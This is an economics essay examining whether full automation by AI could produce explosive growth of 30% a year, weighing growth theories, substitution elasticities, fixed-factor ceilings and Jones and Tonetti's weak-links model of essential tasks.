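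The institutional explanation accounts better for why some countries grew rich before others than for why growth accelerated over ten thousand years. Applied to AI, it implies that a vast supply of machine workers would raise growth most where laws and organisations let firms use them. Spending more money does not reliably improve a legal system, so institutions could become the limit on growth once labour is plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the theory is a reason to be less confident in the forecast of explosive growth, but they still find the basic argument persuasive.

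In a third group of theories, known as second-wave endogenous models, a larger population supports more products, so the number of researchers working on each product stays about the same, and so does the growth rate. In Pietro Peretto's model, whose odd implications Davidson noted, this balance results from firms' pursuit of profit, but it may still require a precise coincidence. The model assumes that firms' fixed costs rise in proportion to technology, and Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would no longer be steady if they rose slightly more slowly.

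The evidence from Bloom and colleagues doesn't disprove these models. If firms switch to a new product once the old one becomes too hard to improve, research on each product can yield less and less while the economy as a whole keeps growing steadily.

The implications of these models for AI depend on why spreading research across products is worthwhile. One possibility is that extra researchers on the same product soon get in each other's way, so that its production can improve by at most, say, 2% a year. AI workers could still build more AI workers, but the rate at which they multiply would rise by only 2% a year. An economy growing at 10% a year would need about 55 years to reach 30% growth, and about 23 years even if the limit were 5%.

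The other possibility is that firms spread research too thinly because each wants its own patent or trade secret. If so, AI researchers who coordinated on a few products could speed up growth enormously, even if their number never increased. But that would mean economies have wasted most of their research effort for more than a century, which is hard to believe.

| Explanation of past growth | If AI replaces workers |
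|---|---|
| More people produce more ideas | Growth accelerates until some other limit stops it |
| Occasional jumps between growth rates | Another jump is possible, of unknown size |
| Institutions | Growth rises most where laws and organisations permit it |
| New products absorb research, and each can improve only so fast | Growth accelerates, perhaps over decades |
| New products absorb research wastefully | Growth could rise very fast with better coordination |

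All these explanations allow much faster growth, so explosive growth can seem possible even to someone who rejects the population account. They differ on how reliably automation would lead to it. None of them specifies every input that an economy growing at 30% would need.

### An only limit and a first limit

Suppose the population account is entirely correct about the past, and imagine two economies that a shortage of labour holds to 3% growth. In the first, nothing else would stop growth from reaching 30%. In the second, some input that is plentiful today cannot expand by more than 8% a year. As long as labour holds both economies to 3%, that input remains plentiful, and the two can have the same output, wages and research spending in every year. Even another century of such data would not show which economy had the 8% limit.

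The record of growth since 1880 is evidence that labour is a limit, and good evidence that no other input has held growth far below the rate labour allows. But it fits equally well whether labour is the only limit or just the first one growth reaches. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before looking at the record should still think so afterwards.

Without evidence for a second limit, it is sensible to prefer the simpler model with only one when explaining the past, because a second limit would explain nothing more. But a forecast that leaves it out assumes that every other input can expand by 30% a year, or that producers can find a substitute for it. That assumption covers a very large number of inputs, and the model's simplicity is little reason to believe it.

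China's four decades of growth at about 9.5% a year suggest that a large economy can build factories, train workers and reorganise itself at that pace. But China could copy foreign technology and buy materials and machines from a world economy that was growing much more slowly. The world as a whole has no outside economy to buy from. Davidson still takes some encouragement from China, because growth of 30% a year would be only about three times as fast.

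His more important reply is that before 1880 more output led to more people, and growth accelerated. After full automation, more output would similarly lead to more AI workers.

The best historical evidence for the forecast comes from the period when higher output led to a larger population, because only then could labour accumulate. The supply of land hardly changed in that period, and Kremer suggests that about a third would be a generous estimate of land's share of income in such economies. If the population account is right, growth accelerated despite this large fixed input, so a sceptic who thinks that any important fixed input must prevent acceleration has to explain why land did not.

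The historical evidence covers only low rates of growth. In the data Roodman used, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An input whose supply could grow by at most 5% a year would not have slowed any economy in that period. It would prevent explosive growth today unless producers could use it much more efficiently or replace it.

Slow growth also gave people time to adapt. At 0.3% a year, an economy takes about 230 years to double, so a mine that takes ten years to open causes no difficulty. At 30%, the economy would double almost four times before the mine produced anything. The same delay could therefore hold back growth in an AI economy, even if the total quantity of ore were the same as in 1400.

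The inputs differ too. Growing populations before 1880 mainly needed more food, fuel, tools and housing, and most families could produce much of this with methods they already knew. An AI workforce needs advanced chips, the specialised factories that make them and large amounts of electricity. The older economies used none of these, so they can't show how fast the supply could expand.

Davidson partly answers the concern about speed. Someone in 1750 who relied on past experience would have wrongly ruled out growth of 3%, and someone in 5000 BC would have wrongly ruled out 0.3%. Economies also changed their inputs as they grew, so history gives some evidence that people find ways round shortages. But it includes only two tenfold increases in the growth rate, both from very low starting points, and the first took more than six thousand years.

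In the same period, one limit may have replaced another. Davidson mentions that the fixed supply of land may have held back growth in ancient times, until the Industrial Revolution relieved the shortage. In that case, labour became the main limit only after land stopped being one. An economist in 1700 with a good model of land and harvests could have used it to predict that growth would rise once people needed less land, but not that a new limit would hold growth to about 2% per person. The chance of this happening again depends partly on how often it has happened before, but even one case is a reason not to treat labour as the last limit.

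### What the 75% credence covers

After weighing the competing theories, Davidson judged it roughly 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of modern incomes. He did not calculate this figure. He based it partly on the difficulty of explaining steady growth with other theories without assuming a precise coincidence, and partly on how well the population account fits the longer record. The estimate is reasonable, but much higher confidence would be hard to justify given the problems with the ancient data and the shortage of decisive modern tests.

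This credence is about the past, however, so someone could raise it to 100% and still expect AI to increase growth only to 8%, because they believe that labour was the first limit and that another would stop growth from rising much further. The credence doesn't set an upper bound on confidence in the forecast either, because some models that are inconsistent with the population account also predict explosive growth after full automation.

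Davidson calculates his forecast separately. He starts with 80% confidence in theories that attribute growth to new ideas, raises the figure to 90% because other models also predict explosive growth, and then lowers it to 80% because all the models might fail in an economy where machines can replace every worker. The final 80% is his estimate of the chance that AI workers would cause explosive growth if no unanticipated bottleneck prevented it. He multiplies this by a 75% chance that none does, which gives about 60%.

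The two 75% figures match only by coincidence. Davidson bases the first on a long study of growth theories and the second on very little research. Better evidence that population growth explains the last century's economic growth would strengthen the first figure and leave the second almost unchanged.

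## How an input that is cheap today can come to limit output

Economic history cannot show which input would run short once labour was plentiful. It could be one that the economy now spends very little on. How much it would limit growth depends mostly on how easily firms could use something else in its place. An input that earns 5% of today's income barely slows growth if substitution is fairly easy, but it can stop growth after output has risen only a few times over if substitution is hard.

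### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input falls by 1% relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Trammell and Korinek give bicycle frames and wheels as an example where σ is zero, because a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels whatever they cost.

If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1, buyers switch away from a scarce input so readily that its share of spending falls. If σ is below 1, the input's price rises by more than its relative quantity falls, so its share of spending rises. For example, people spent a larger part of their income on food when it was much scarcer.

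Growth models usually include this through the constant-elasticity production function, which assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input the economy has. With two inputs it is:

Y = [0.95·X^ρ + 0.05·F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is an input in fixed supply, and X is everything that investment can expand, including AI workers. X, F and output Y are measured as multiples of their present amounts, so all three start at 1. The weights are today's income shares. The parameter ρ is another way of expressing σ, and it is negative when σ is below 1.

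A 5% share is realistic for natural resources, which earn slightly less than that, according to Trammell and Korinek. But F could be any input that investment cannot increase, including one that nobody has thought of.

### From a small drag to a ceiling

As σ approaches 1, the function becomes X^0.95·F^0.05. The fixed factor lowers β, the returns to scale on accumulable inputs, from 1 to 0.95. The sum of β and the returns to research falls only from 1.32 to 1.27, so growth still accelerates. Output has no ceiling, but doubling it requires increasing X by 107% instead of 100%.

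When σ is 1/2, ρ is −1 and the function becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.95/X + 0.05/F)

If a job takes 100 minutes and 5 of them cannot be shortened, it will still take 5 minutes even if the rest takes no time, so it can never go more than 20 times as fast. By the same arithmetic, output can never exceed 20 times its present level, even if X grows without limit.

Output has a ceiling of this kind whenever σ is below 1. As X grows, the term containing X shrinks towards zero, and output approaches 0.05^(1/ρ).

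| σ | ρ | Ceiling on output (today = 1) | Longest possible run of 30% growth | Output when the return on investment has halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | No limit | About 500,000 |
| 2/3 | −1/2 | 400 | 23 years | 24 |
| 1/2 | −1 | 20 | 11 years | 6.6 |
| 1/3 | −2 | 4.5 | 6 years | 2.8 |

The ceiling does not depend on how much people invest, but they would probably stop investing long before output reached it. The last column shows how large output is when one more unit of X adds half as much output as it does today, assuming no technical progress. At σ = 2/3, the ceiling is 400 times present output, but the return on investment halves by the time output is 24 times its present level.

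Even the lowest ceiling in the table allows a single year of 30% growth. A decade of 30% growth is impossible at σ = 1/3, where growth over ten years cannot average more than about 16% a year. At σ = 1/2 it is possible in principle, but the other inputs would have to grow 42-fold to produce the 14-fold increase in output that a decade of 30% growth implies.

A rising price does not prove that an input limits growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, under which a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Applied to inputs, this definition would make F a bottleneck at σ = 1, because its price keeps rising with output. But output at σ = 1 has no ceiling, and growth can still accelerate. For a forecast of explosive growth,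 the narrower question is whether the input holds back total output.

### An income share that does not stay small

In the constant-elasticity function, the fixed factor's share of income is 0.05·Y^(−ρ). Without technical progress, it changes as follows:

| Output (today = 1) | σ = 1 | σ = 2/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
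| 10 | 5% | 16% | 50% | Out of reach |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | Out of reach | Out of reach |

Whenever output has a ceiling, the share approaches 100% as output nears that ceiling. Today's share is the same in all four columns, so we cannot tell from it which column describes the economy.

Growth slows as output rises. Suppose it starts at 30%, and people keep investing the same fraction of output in new machines and AI workers. At σ = 1/2, growth falls to 27% when output has doubled, 19% when it has grown fivefold and 8% when it has grown tenfold. At σ = 1, growth would still be about 27% after a tenfold increase in output.

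The rising share also undermines the test for accelerating growth, because β equals 1 minus the fixed factor's share and so is constant only when σ is 1. Growth can accelerate only while that share is no more than 32%. At σ = 1/2, the share passes this limit once extra inputs have raised output 6.4-fold, not counting gains from technology. At σ = 1/3, it does so at 2.5-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu regard today's high returns to scale as reasonably good evidence that growth would accelerate for a time after full automation, but they accept that it might stop accelerating before the growth rate reached 30%.

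Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit from natural resources is unlikely in the foreseeable future, partly because the resource share is low and not appreciably rising. The low share is weak evidence, for the reason the table shows, but the flat trend is more informative. If σ were 1/2 and the effective supply of resources had stayed the same, their share would have doubled every time output doubled. So either σ is close to 1 or supply and efficiency have kept pace with output. But world output has been growing at around 3% a year, and keeping pace with 30% would be much harder.

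### Limits on how fast an input can grow

So far F has been fixed, which limits the level of output. Other inputs can grow indefinitely, but only up to a certain speed, however much people spend on them. These inputs limit output's growth rate instead.

Suppose F can grow by at most 8% a year while output grows by 30%. At σ = 1, this lowers growth by only about one percentage point. At σ = 1/2, the ceiling on output rises by 8% a year, which extends the longest possible run of 30% growth from 11 years to 16. After that, growth falls towards 8%. Trammell and Korinek describe the general result that when inputs are hard to replace, output ends up growing at the rate of the slowest-growing input, whose share of income approaches 100%.

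Building time is a milder obstacle, because firms can start early. If new capacity takes five years to build and has to grow in line with output, firms need capacity under construction equal to about 16% of what they already use when the economy grows at 3% a year, and about 270% when it grows at 30%. Building that much ties up a great deal of investment and requires firms to foresee demand nearly four times today's, but it does not set a maximum growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that slow investment would prevent explosive growth only if the capital stock adjusted much more slowly than the economy was growing.

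Experiments are harder to start early if each one depends on the result of the last. Trammell and Korinek describe a model in which more researchers speed up technical progress, but only up to a maximum rate, perhaps because some experiments have to be done in sequence. Automating research would then bring progress to that maximum sooner but would not raise the maximum. They add that better technology might raise it, for example by making research easier to divide among many machines, but say that we can only speculate about how much.

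Inputs other than researchers can also limit research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), whether one input holds back AI research depends on how complementary the inputs are, and AI laboratories already use a large part of their computing power for experiments. If experiments and reasoning are hard to substitute for each other, adding AI researchers will achieve little without more computing power for experiments. Trammell and Korinek suggest that the information people gain from making and using products could also become a limit. Language models learned from the vast amount of text already on the internet. If further progress depends on what people and machines learn as they work, research can advance only as fast as the economy produces that experience.

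Some limits on the growth rate are commercial. An inventor profits only until someone else improves on the invention. If improvements came ever faster, each would be replaced before it repaid its cost, so firms would invest less in research. In models with this mechanism, automating research may not raise growth at all, although a government could avoid the problem by paying for research directly.

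A cap on technical progress and a fixed factor can together prevent explosive growth even if neither would do so alone, so someone who tested them separately would wrongly dismiss both. Suppose sequential experiments hold technical progress to 1% a year. If investment could expand every physical input, growth would still keep rising, though slowly. Growth would also accelerate if there were a fixed factor with a 5% share and σ = 1 but no cap on technical progress. With both obstacles, by Trammell and Korinek's formula, growth settles at the rate of technical progress divided by the fixed factor's share, which is 1% divided by 5%, or 20% a year.

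With technical progress of 1.5% a year, the same formula gives 30%. But an economy may take a very long time to reach this long-run rate. If people save a constant share of output and the capital stock starts out growing at 3% a year, its growth rate takes nearly 150 years to reach even 15%.

### Ways round a scarce input

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to use the scarce input more efficiently. If each unit of F supports twice as much output, the ceiling doubles. But once output is near the ceiling, it can grow by 30% a year only if efficiency in using F also rises by 30% a year.

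Firms would have a strong incentive to economise on the scarcest input, because Trammell and Korinek explain that technology that does so is usually the most profitable to develop. Labour has been the scarce input since the Industrial Revolution, and technology has made it about 2% more productive each year in the developed world. That is far below 30%, despite two centuries of strong incentives. An AI economy could put vastly more research into economising on its scarce input, so its rate might be much higher.

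More research can overcome the limit only if its returns are high enough. Near the ceiling, extra machines add almost nothing, and the money for research grows only as fast as the scarce input becomes more efficient. Growth can then hold steady only if 1% more research makes the input go at least 1% further, meaning that r for that input is at least 1. Estimates of r are 0.32 for the whole US economy and about 5 for computer chips. A scarce input would therefore hold growth back for a long time if it improved at the average rate, but not if it improved as readily as chips have.

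Substitutes can matter even if they are far too expensive to use now. Suppose firms could make a replacement for F out of ordinary machinery at 25 times F's present price. At σ = 1/2, the price of F rises with the square of output, so the replacement becomes worth using once output has grown fivefold. From then on, investment can expand every input. Growth that started at 30% settles at about 19% instead of falling to zero. The growth forecast would still be wrong, but output could keep growing without limit.

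Nobody buys a substitute at 25 times the price today, so it would not show up in current data. A forecaster who allows for unknown bottlenecks should also allow for unknown substitutes, which are just as hard to list. Sometimes the substitute is a more laborious way of getting the same thing. The rare-earth metals used in electronics are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, and Trammell and Korinek argue that they should not limit growth permanently as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. A shortage of ore then becomes a need for more energy, which may or may not be easier to supply.

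New products can also help when an input is scarce. Consumers' substitution between goods follows the same mathematics as substitution between inputs. If AI invents products that people want and that need little of the scarce input, spending can shift towards them and measured output can keep growing. But if people mainly want more of the goods that depend on that input, making everything else cheaper will add less and less to output.

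Companies can also redesign how they work, but this takes time. A factory owner facing a shortage this month can do little except pay more. Given ten years, the same owner can install different equipment, move, or change the product. So σ is usually higher over long periods than over short ones. Explosive growth would leave less time to adapt. An economy growing at 30% a year would reach a ceiling of 20 times present output in about 11 years. The relevant σ is the one for that period, which may be lower than the σ that describes how economies have adapted over a century.

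A constant σ is therefore a rough approximation. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity between labour and capital may depend on the amount of each and may change over time. The ceilings in the first table show how sensitive output is to σ and are not predictions. Estimates of σ from past automation are relevant, as are the tasks that might still need people, but neither shows how easily firms could replace an input that has never been scarce.

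### Land and wages after full automation

Economists have modeled what happens when machines can do all human work but some other input remains fixed. They usually call that input land, though it could be minerals, energy or space. The input's owners gain in all of these models, but growth stops in only some of them.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, start with an economy that automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely. They then add a fixed factor that earns 10% of income, with σ = 1. With this factor, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than the machine that could do the same job. Capital stops growing when its return just covers depreciation and people's preference for spending now rather than later.

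This result supports sceptics less strongly than it appears to, because it depends on the assumption that automation is the only technical progress. Even under that assumption, growth can be explosive before it eventually ends. With a 10% fixed factor, capital has to grow about a thousandfold for its return to halve, and by then output has grown about five-hundredfold.

In another version, Korinek and Suh remove the fixed factor and let machines do research. Growth then accelerates and wages rise with it. They expect fixed factors to eventually limit both production and research, but they do not model fixed factors and automated research together.

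Robin Hanson's 2001 model combines a fixed supply of land with continuing technical progress, though it takes the progress as given. As Trammell and Korinek describe it, computing costs halve every two years, and firms start using robots as workers once robots cost less than human labour. Output grows by 4.3% a year before the robots arrive and by 45% a year afterwards, despite the fixed land. Because σ is 1, land's share of income stays constant, so rents rise as fast as output. In a simplified version of the model, wages fall to zero because the supply of machine labour grows faster than output.

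Trammell and Korinek also summarise a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which σ between land and the other inputs is below 1. At first, land is plentiful enough that its share of income is small, and wages stay level as machines accumulate. Later, land limits output, its owners receive nearly all income, and wages fall towards zero. The same thing happens in any production model with a fixed resource that is hard to replace, so such a resource would have the same effect as land even if nobody had named it.

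Wages fall to zero in that model because people keep saving a constant share of their income even when the return is tiny. In Korinek and Suh's model, people stop saving earlier, so wages end up low but above zero. The 5% example shows why they might stop. At σ = 1/2, the combined income of workers and machines peaks at about five times today's level, when output has grown tenfold. Any further growth in output goes to the owners of the fixed factor, along with some of the income that had gone to workers and machines.

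Wages can rise despite a fixed factor if machines are imperfect substitutes for people. In Trammell and Korinek's version with σ = 1 for land, if land's share is 5% and all technical progress makes machines more productive, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20. Machines can be very good substitutes for people and still meet this condition. If they are perfect substitutes, wages fall.

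Falling wages would be poor evidence that growth was about to stop, since in Hanson's model wages fall while growth is 45%. Rising rents are a better sign, but they can also occur when growth has no ceiling, and some fixed inputs never become expensive. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song 2026) gives a theoretical example in which a fixed stock of computing hardware loses its rent as technology improves, unless a binding limit on how much the hardware can process keeps the rent high.

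The purchase price of an asset such as land could give an earlier warning of scarcity than the rent it earns now. Land is worth more today if investors expect high rents in twenty years, so its price could jump well before land's share of income changed. But prices can give this warning only for inputs that people can own and that investors already expect to become scarce, so they would not reveal a bottleneck that nobody has identified.

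## What past automation shows about essential tasks

Nobody can measure σ, the elasticity of substitution, for an input that has never been scarce. The closest evidence is economic growth over the past century, when machines took over many tasks while people still had to do the rest. It gives some idea of how much a few slowly improving tasks hold back a whole economy.

Charles Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to measure how much essential tasks slow growth, and their results suggest the effect is large. If automation continues at its past pace, growth in their simulations is still below 3% a year after fifty years. But the essential tasks in their model slow growth because they need people, and once machines can do all of them, growth becomes explosive in this model too.

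### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had earlier modelled AI as the latest form of automation. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise that work, automating research could make growth accelerate without limit under certain conditions, but growth could also stay low even when automation was nearly complete. The reason is Baumol's cost disease, in which the products of a fast-improving part of the economy become cheap and spending shifts towards whatever has not improved.

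In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's study, Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours in 2018 with a single combine harvester. Agriculture once made up about half of GDP but now makes up only a couple of per cent, so even a very large improvement in harvesting barely affects the total. He expects something similar from self-driving cars. They would replace drivers, but getting people across town faster would require a new form of transport, not just more self-driving cars.

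Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. One example in his talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) is radiology. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans was only part of their job. Jones's largest example is computing, where a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

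These cases show that an input can improve enormously without raising the growth rate, but not how much growth would speed up if machines took over more of the remaining tasks.

### How much growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a fixed set of tasks. They combine the tasks with the constant-elasticity function, and σ between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential. Output of each task i is

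Yᵢ = ψₖᵢ·Kᵢ + ψₗᵢ·Lᵢ

where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and the two ψ terms measure how productive they are at it. Within a task, a machine can replace a worker completely. Between tasks, replacement is difficult, and no amount of welding makes up for missing windscreens.

Firms automate a task when using machines becomes cheaper than using people. At that point the two cost the same, so switching adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

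Measuring this requires an estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got theirs, which they call a "heroic measurement", from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They had it list the essential tasks in an industry, such as 100 in car manufacturing, and estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the tasks people still did each year.

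Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that the tasks firms automate next have labour costs at least as high as those of the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. People are slow and expensive at the tasks machines do well, so firms automate those tasks first.

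Productivity in private business, meaning output for a given amount of capital and labour, grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. On the automated tasks, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Jones and Tonetti calculated that at least 87% of the productivity growth would not have happened if firms had automated nothing further after 1950, even with machines and people improving just as they did. The better machines could have done only the third of tasks that machines already did, and the other two thirds would have held output down.

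The result varies with two numbers that nobody knows well:

| Assumption | Machines' improvement relative to people, per year | Productivity growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | At least 2.2 points | At least 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | At least 3.6 points | At least 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | At least 6.2 points | At least 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | At least 0.1 points | Not reported |

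A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because, if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the data no longer show that machines improved appreciably faster than people. The estimates have also changed between drafts. Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more in January 2026, and the March version still includes a warning that the numbers may change.

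The data do not test whether the tasks are essential, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for essential tasks, and they chose a σ below 1 before they began. The exercise does support the claim that growth came mostly from extending machines to new tasks and much less from improving them at old ones. That claim holds for every σ in the table, but it depends on the automation estimates being roughly right.

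### Simulated futures

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti assume that research improves the machines. More output funds more research, better machines automate more tasks, and output rises again. They set the returns to research at about a third, close to the 0.32 in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, and keep σ at 0.3.

They run the model with machines improving at the rate they estimate for private business as a whole, and again with machines everywhere improving as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap with people was 9.5 points a year. For each they consider three possibilities about the last human tasks. The growth rates are for income per person:

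| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Machines eventually do every task | Explosive, but only after about 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| Human share of tasks shrinks but never reaches zero | Approaches 19%, very slowly | Explosive |
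| People always do 3% of tasks | Eventually falls to 0.5% | Eventually falls to 0.5% |

One of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations appears to meet the definition of explosive growth within about thirty years, although their work is subtitled "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion". Growth in that simulation appears to pass 30% in the early 2050s, judging from how quickly it accelerates between 2030 and 2040. In a still faster version from Jones's May 2026 slides, growth reaches 13% by 2040, and the same extrapolation gives the late 2040s. In the slower of the two original simulations, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

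That simulation may be too early by some years, because it starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice what the United States actually achieves. The slower simulation has a different weakness. Whether growth eventually explodes in it depends on whether a number, Φ, exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation for Φ:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

Here x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the rate at which people improve, and 3% is the initial growth of total output. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the approximation gives a Φ of 0.98, and the full model gives 0.95. Raising x to 1.8% would put the approximation above 1, and raising σ to 0.5 instead would put it at 1.3. The slower simulation is therefore a poor guide to whether growth will ever explode. It is a better guide to the next few decades, because growth changes slowly when Φ is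 near 1.

In the slower simulation, growth follows nearly the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or people always do 3% of the tasks. Growth later explodes with full automation, but falls to 0.5% if people keep 3% of the tasks. An essential task that no machine could ever do would therefore not show up in the growth figures until automation had almost reached it.

### Infinite software

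Charles Jones often illustrates weak links by asking what would happen if software became free and unlimited. Software is about 2% of US GDP. If some tasks account for a share s of total costs and machines become infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When s is 2%, GDP rises by 2% if σ is 1/2 and by 0.9% if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti repeat the calculation for all the thinking work that people do, which they take to be a third of GDP, and find a gain of 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that in the published version of Jones's essay, the corresponding share is half of all inputs, yet the gain is only 19%. Those two figures imply a σ of about 0.2.

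The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out new automation. Unlimited software would let firms automate tasks that people do now, while the calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti estimate that most past growth came from enlarging that set. They present these calculations as warm-up exercises for the full model, and it is a mistake to treat the 2% as a forecast.

The 18% estimate also leaves out workers moving to other tasks. If AI did all the thinking work, the people who used to do it could take up other tasks, and more of those tasks would get done. Jones and Tonetti include this effect in their historical accounting, where automation raises output partly by concentrating labour on fewer tasks. If the displaced workers were as productive in their new tasks as the people and machines already doing them, the gain from automating a third of the economy would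 be about 78% instead of 18%. That is an upper estimate, since an accountant would need time to train as an electrician.

### Fifty per cent or fourfold

The same formula explains a disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson. Davidson argued that AI experts in medicine, law and engineering could greatly raise output before falling prices made their services unimportant. Benjamin Jones replied that prices would fall as soon as quantities rose, so there would be no such interval. He wrote that with "the usual bottleneck parameter", AI could become infinitely productive at half of all tasks and income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson did the same calculation and got a fourfold increase.

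Both answers follow from the formula with s at one half, which makes the gain 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). Davidson used a σ of 2/3. Jones didn't state his, but a 50% gain requires a σ of about 0.37. (A rule of thumb for small shares also gives 50% when σ is 1/2. For a share as large as half, the exact answer at that σ is 100%.)

Neither of them let workers move. In the simplest case, where people do every task at first and are equally productive at all of them, automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for the rest. Every gain then doubles as well:

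| σ | Output if workers stay put (before = 1) | Output if workers move | Years of 30% growth this would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.37 (implied by Jones) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.67 (Davidson) | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |

Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument for explosive growth, besides increasing returns and a fast-growing stock of AI workers, is that the one-off gain from automation can produce very fast growth for a while if the automation happens within a short period. Under the last column's assumption that workers move, automating half of all tasks in three years could push growth past 30% at any σ in the table. Spread over thirty years, the same gain at Jones's σ would add less than 4% a year. No σ in the table allows a full decade of 30% growth from this gain alone, so the argument holds only for the one-year definition of explosive growth,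 not the ten-year one.

Davidson also replied that once people had all the therapy and legal advice they wanted, AI systems could move on to whatever was still scarce, such as construction robots or treatments that greatly extend life. This is possible, but it amounts to AI automating the other half of the tasks. It does not support the fourfold figure, which depends on σ.

### Which σ is right

The evidence favours a value nearer to Jones's. Jones and Tonetti took σ from research on how easily firms substitute capital for labour, rather than estimating it from their automation data. They report that a meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3, while two more recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these are upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital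 and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

If that argument is right, Davidson's 2/3 is possible only at the top of the highest range. But a σ of 0.3 is not well established either. Some studies find 0.5 or more, so σ could be 0.4 or 0.5. The difference matters because at 0.5 the slow simulation's Φ is already above 1.

Jones and Tonetti also note that information technology's share of US private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing extraordinarily fast. A σ below 1 predicts this fall.

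Computers' share of income fell surprisingly little, from 4.3% to 3.0%. Benjamin Jones puts the growth in calculations per unit of cost at more than 30% a year. At that rate, an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.3 would have reduced the share to less than 0.1% if computers had kept doing only the tasks they did in 2000. The share evidently held up because firms found new uses for computers almost as fast as the old uses became cheap. Together, the falls in price and share imply an overall elasticity of about 0.94, or somewhat less if information technology as a whole became cheaper more slowly than raw calculation.

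Tasks may be hard to substitute at any one time even as a cheap input spreads through the economy over decades. Both observations fit Jones and Tonetti's model, in which the set of automated tasks keeps growing. The computer data do not measure how well firms would manage with less of an input. A firm can wait to adopt a new use for cheap computing until it is profitable, but it has to cope with a shortage of an essential input at once.

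### How fast automation would have to be

The simulations derive their long tail of unautomated tasks from past data, which some critics consider obsolete. The blogger Bayesian Investor notes that the series end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems whose learning transfers between tasks. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he expects that around 2030 robots will do general labour as well as a typical person. He thinks Jones's slower simulation implies that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later, and that this difference in timing explains nearly all of the disagreement.

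Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades, including calming a patient with dementia during the night and rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires. For cognitive work, he can cite measurements by the evaluator METR, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks. His extension of that trend to physical work is a forecast about engineering, and he has much less data to support it.

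Jones and Tonetti's equations show how much automation would have to speed up to produce explosive growth. If capital's share of income stays constant, income per person grows at roughly 0.5% plus x/(1 − σ), where x is the rate at which machines take over the remaining human tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. For growth of 30% a year with σ at 0.3, machines would have to take over about 17% of those tasks every year, around ten times the historical rate. With σ at 2/3, they would have to take over about 8%. The fastest rate in their data is a little over 4% a year, in the computer industry.

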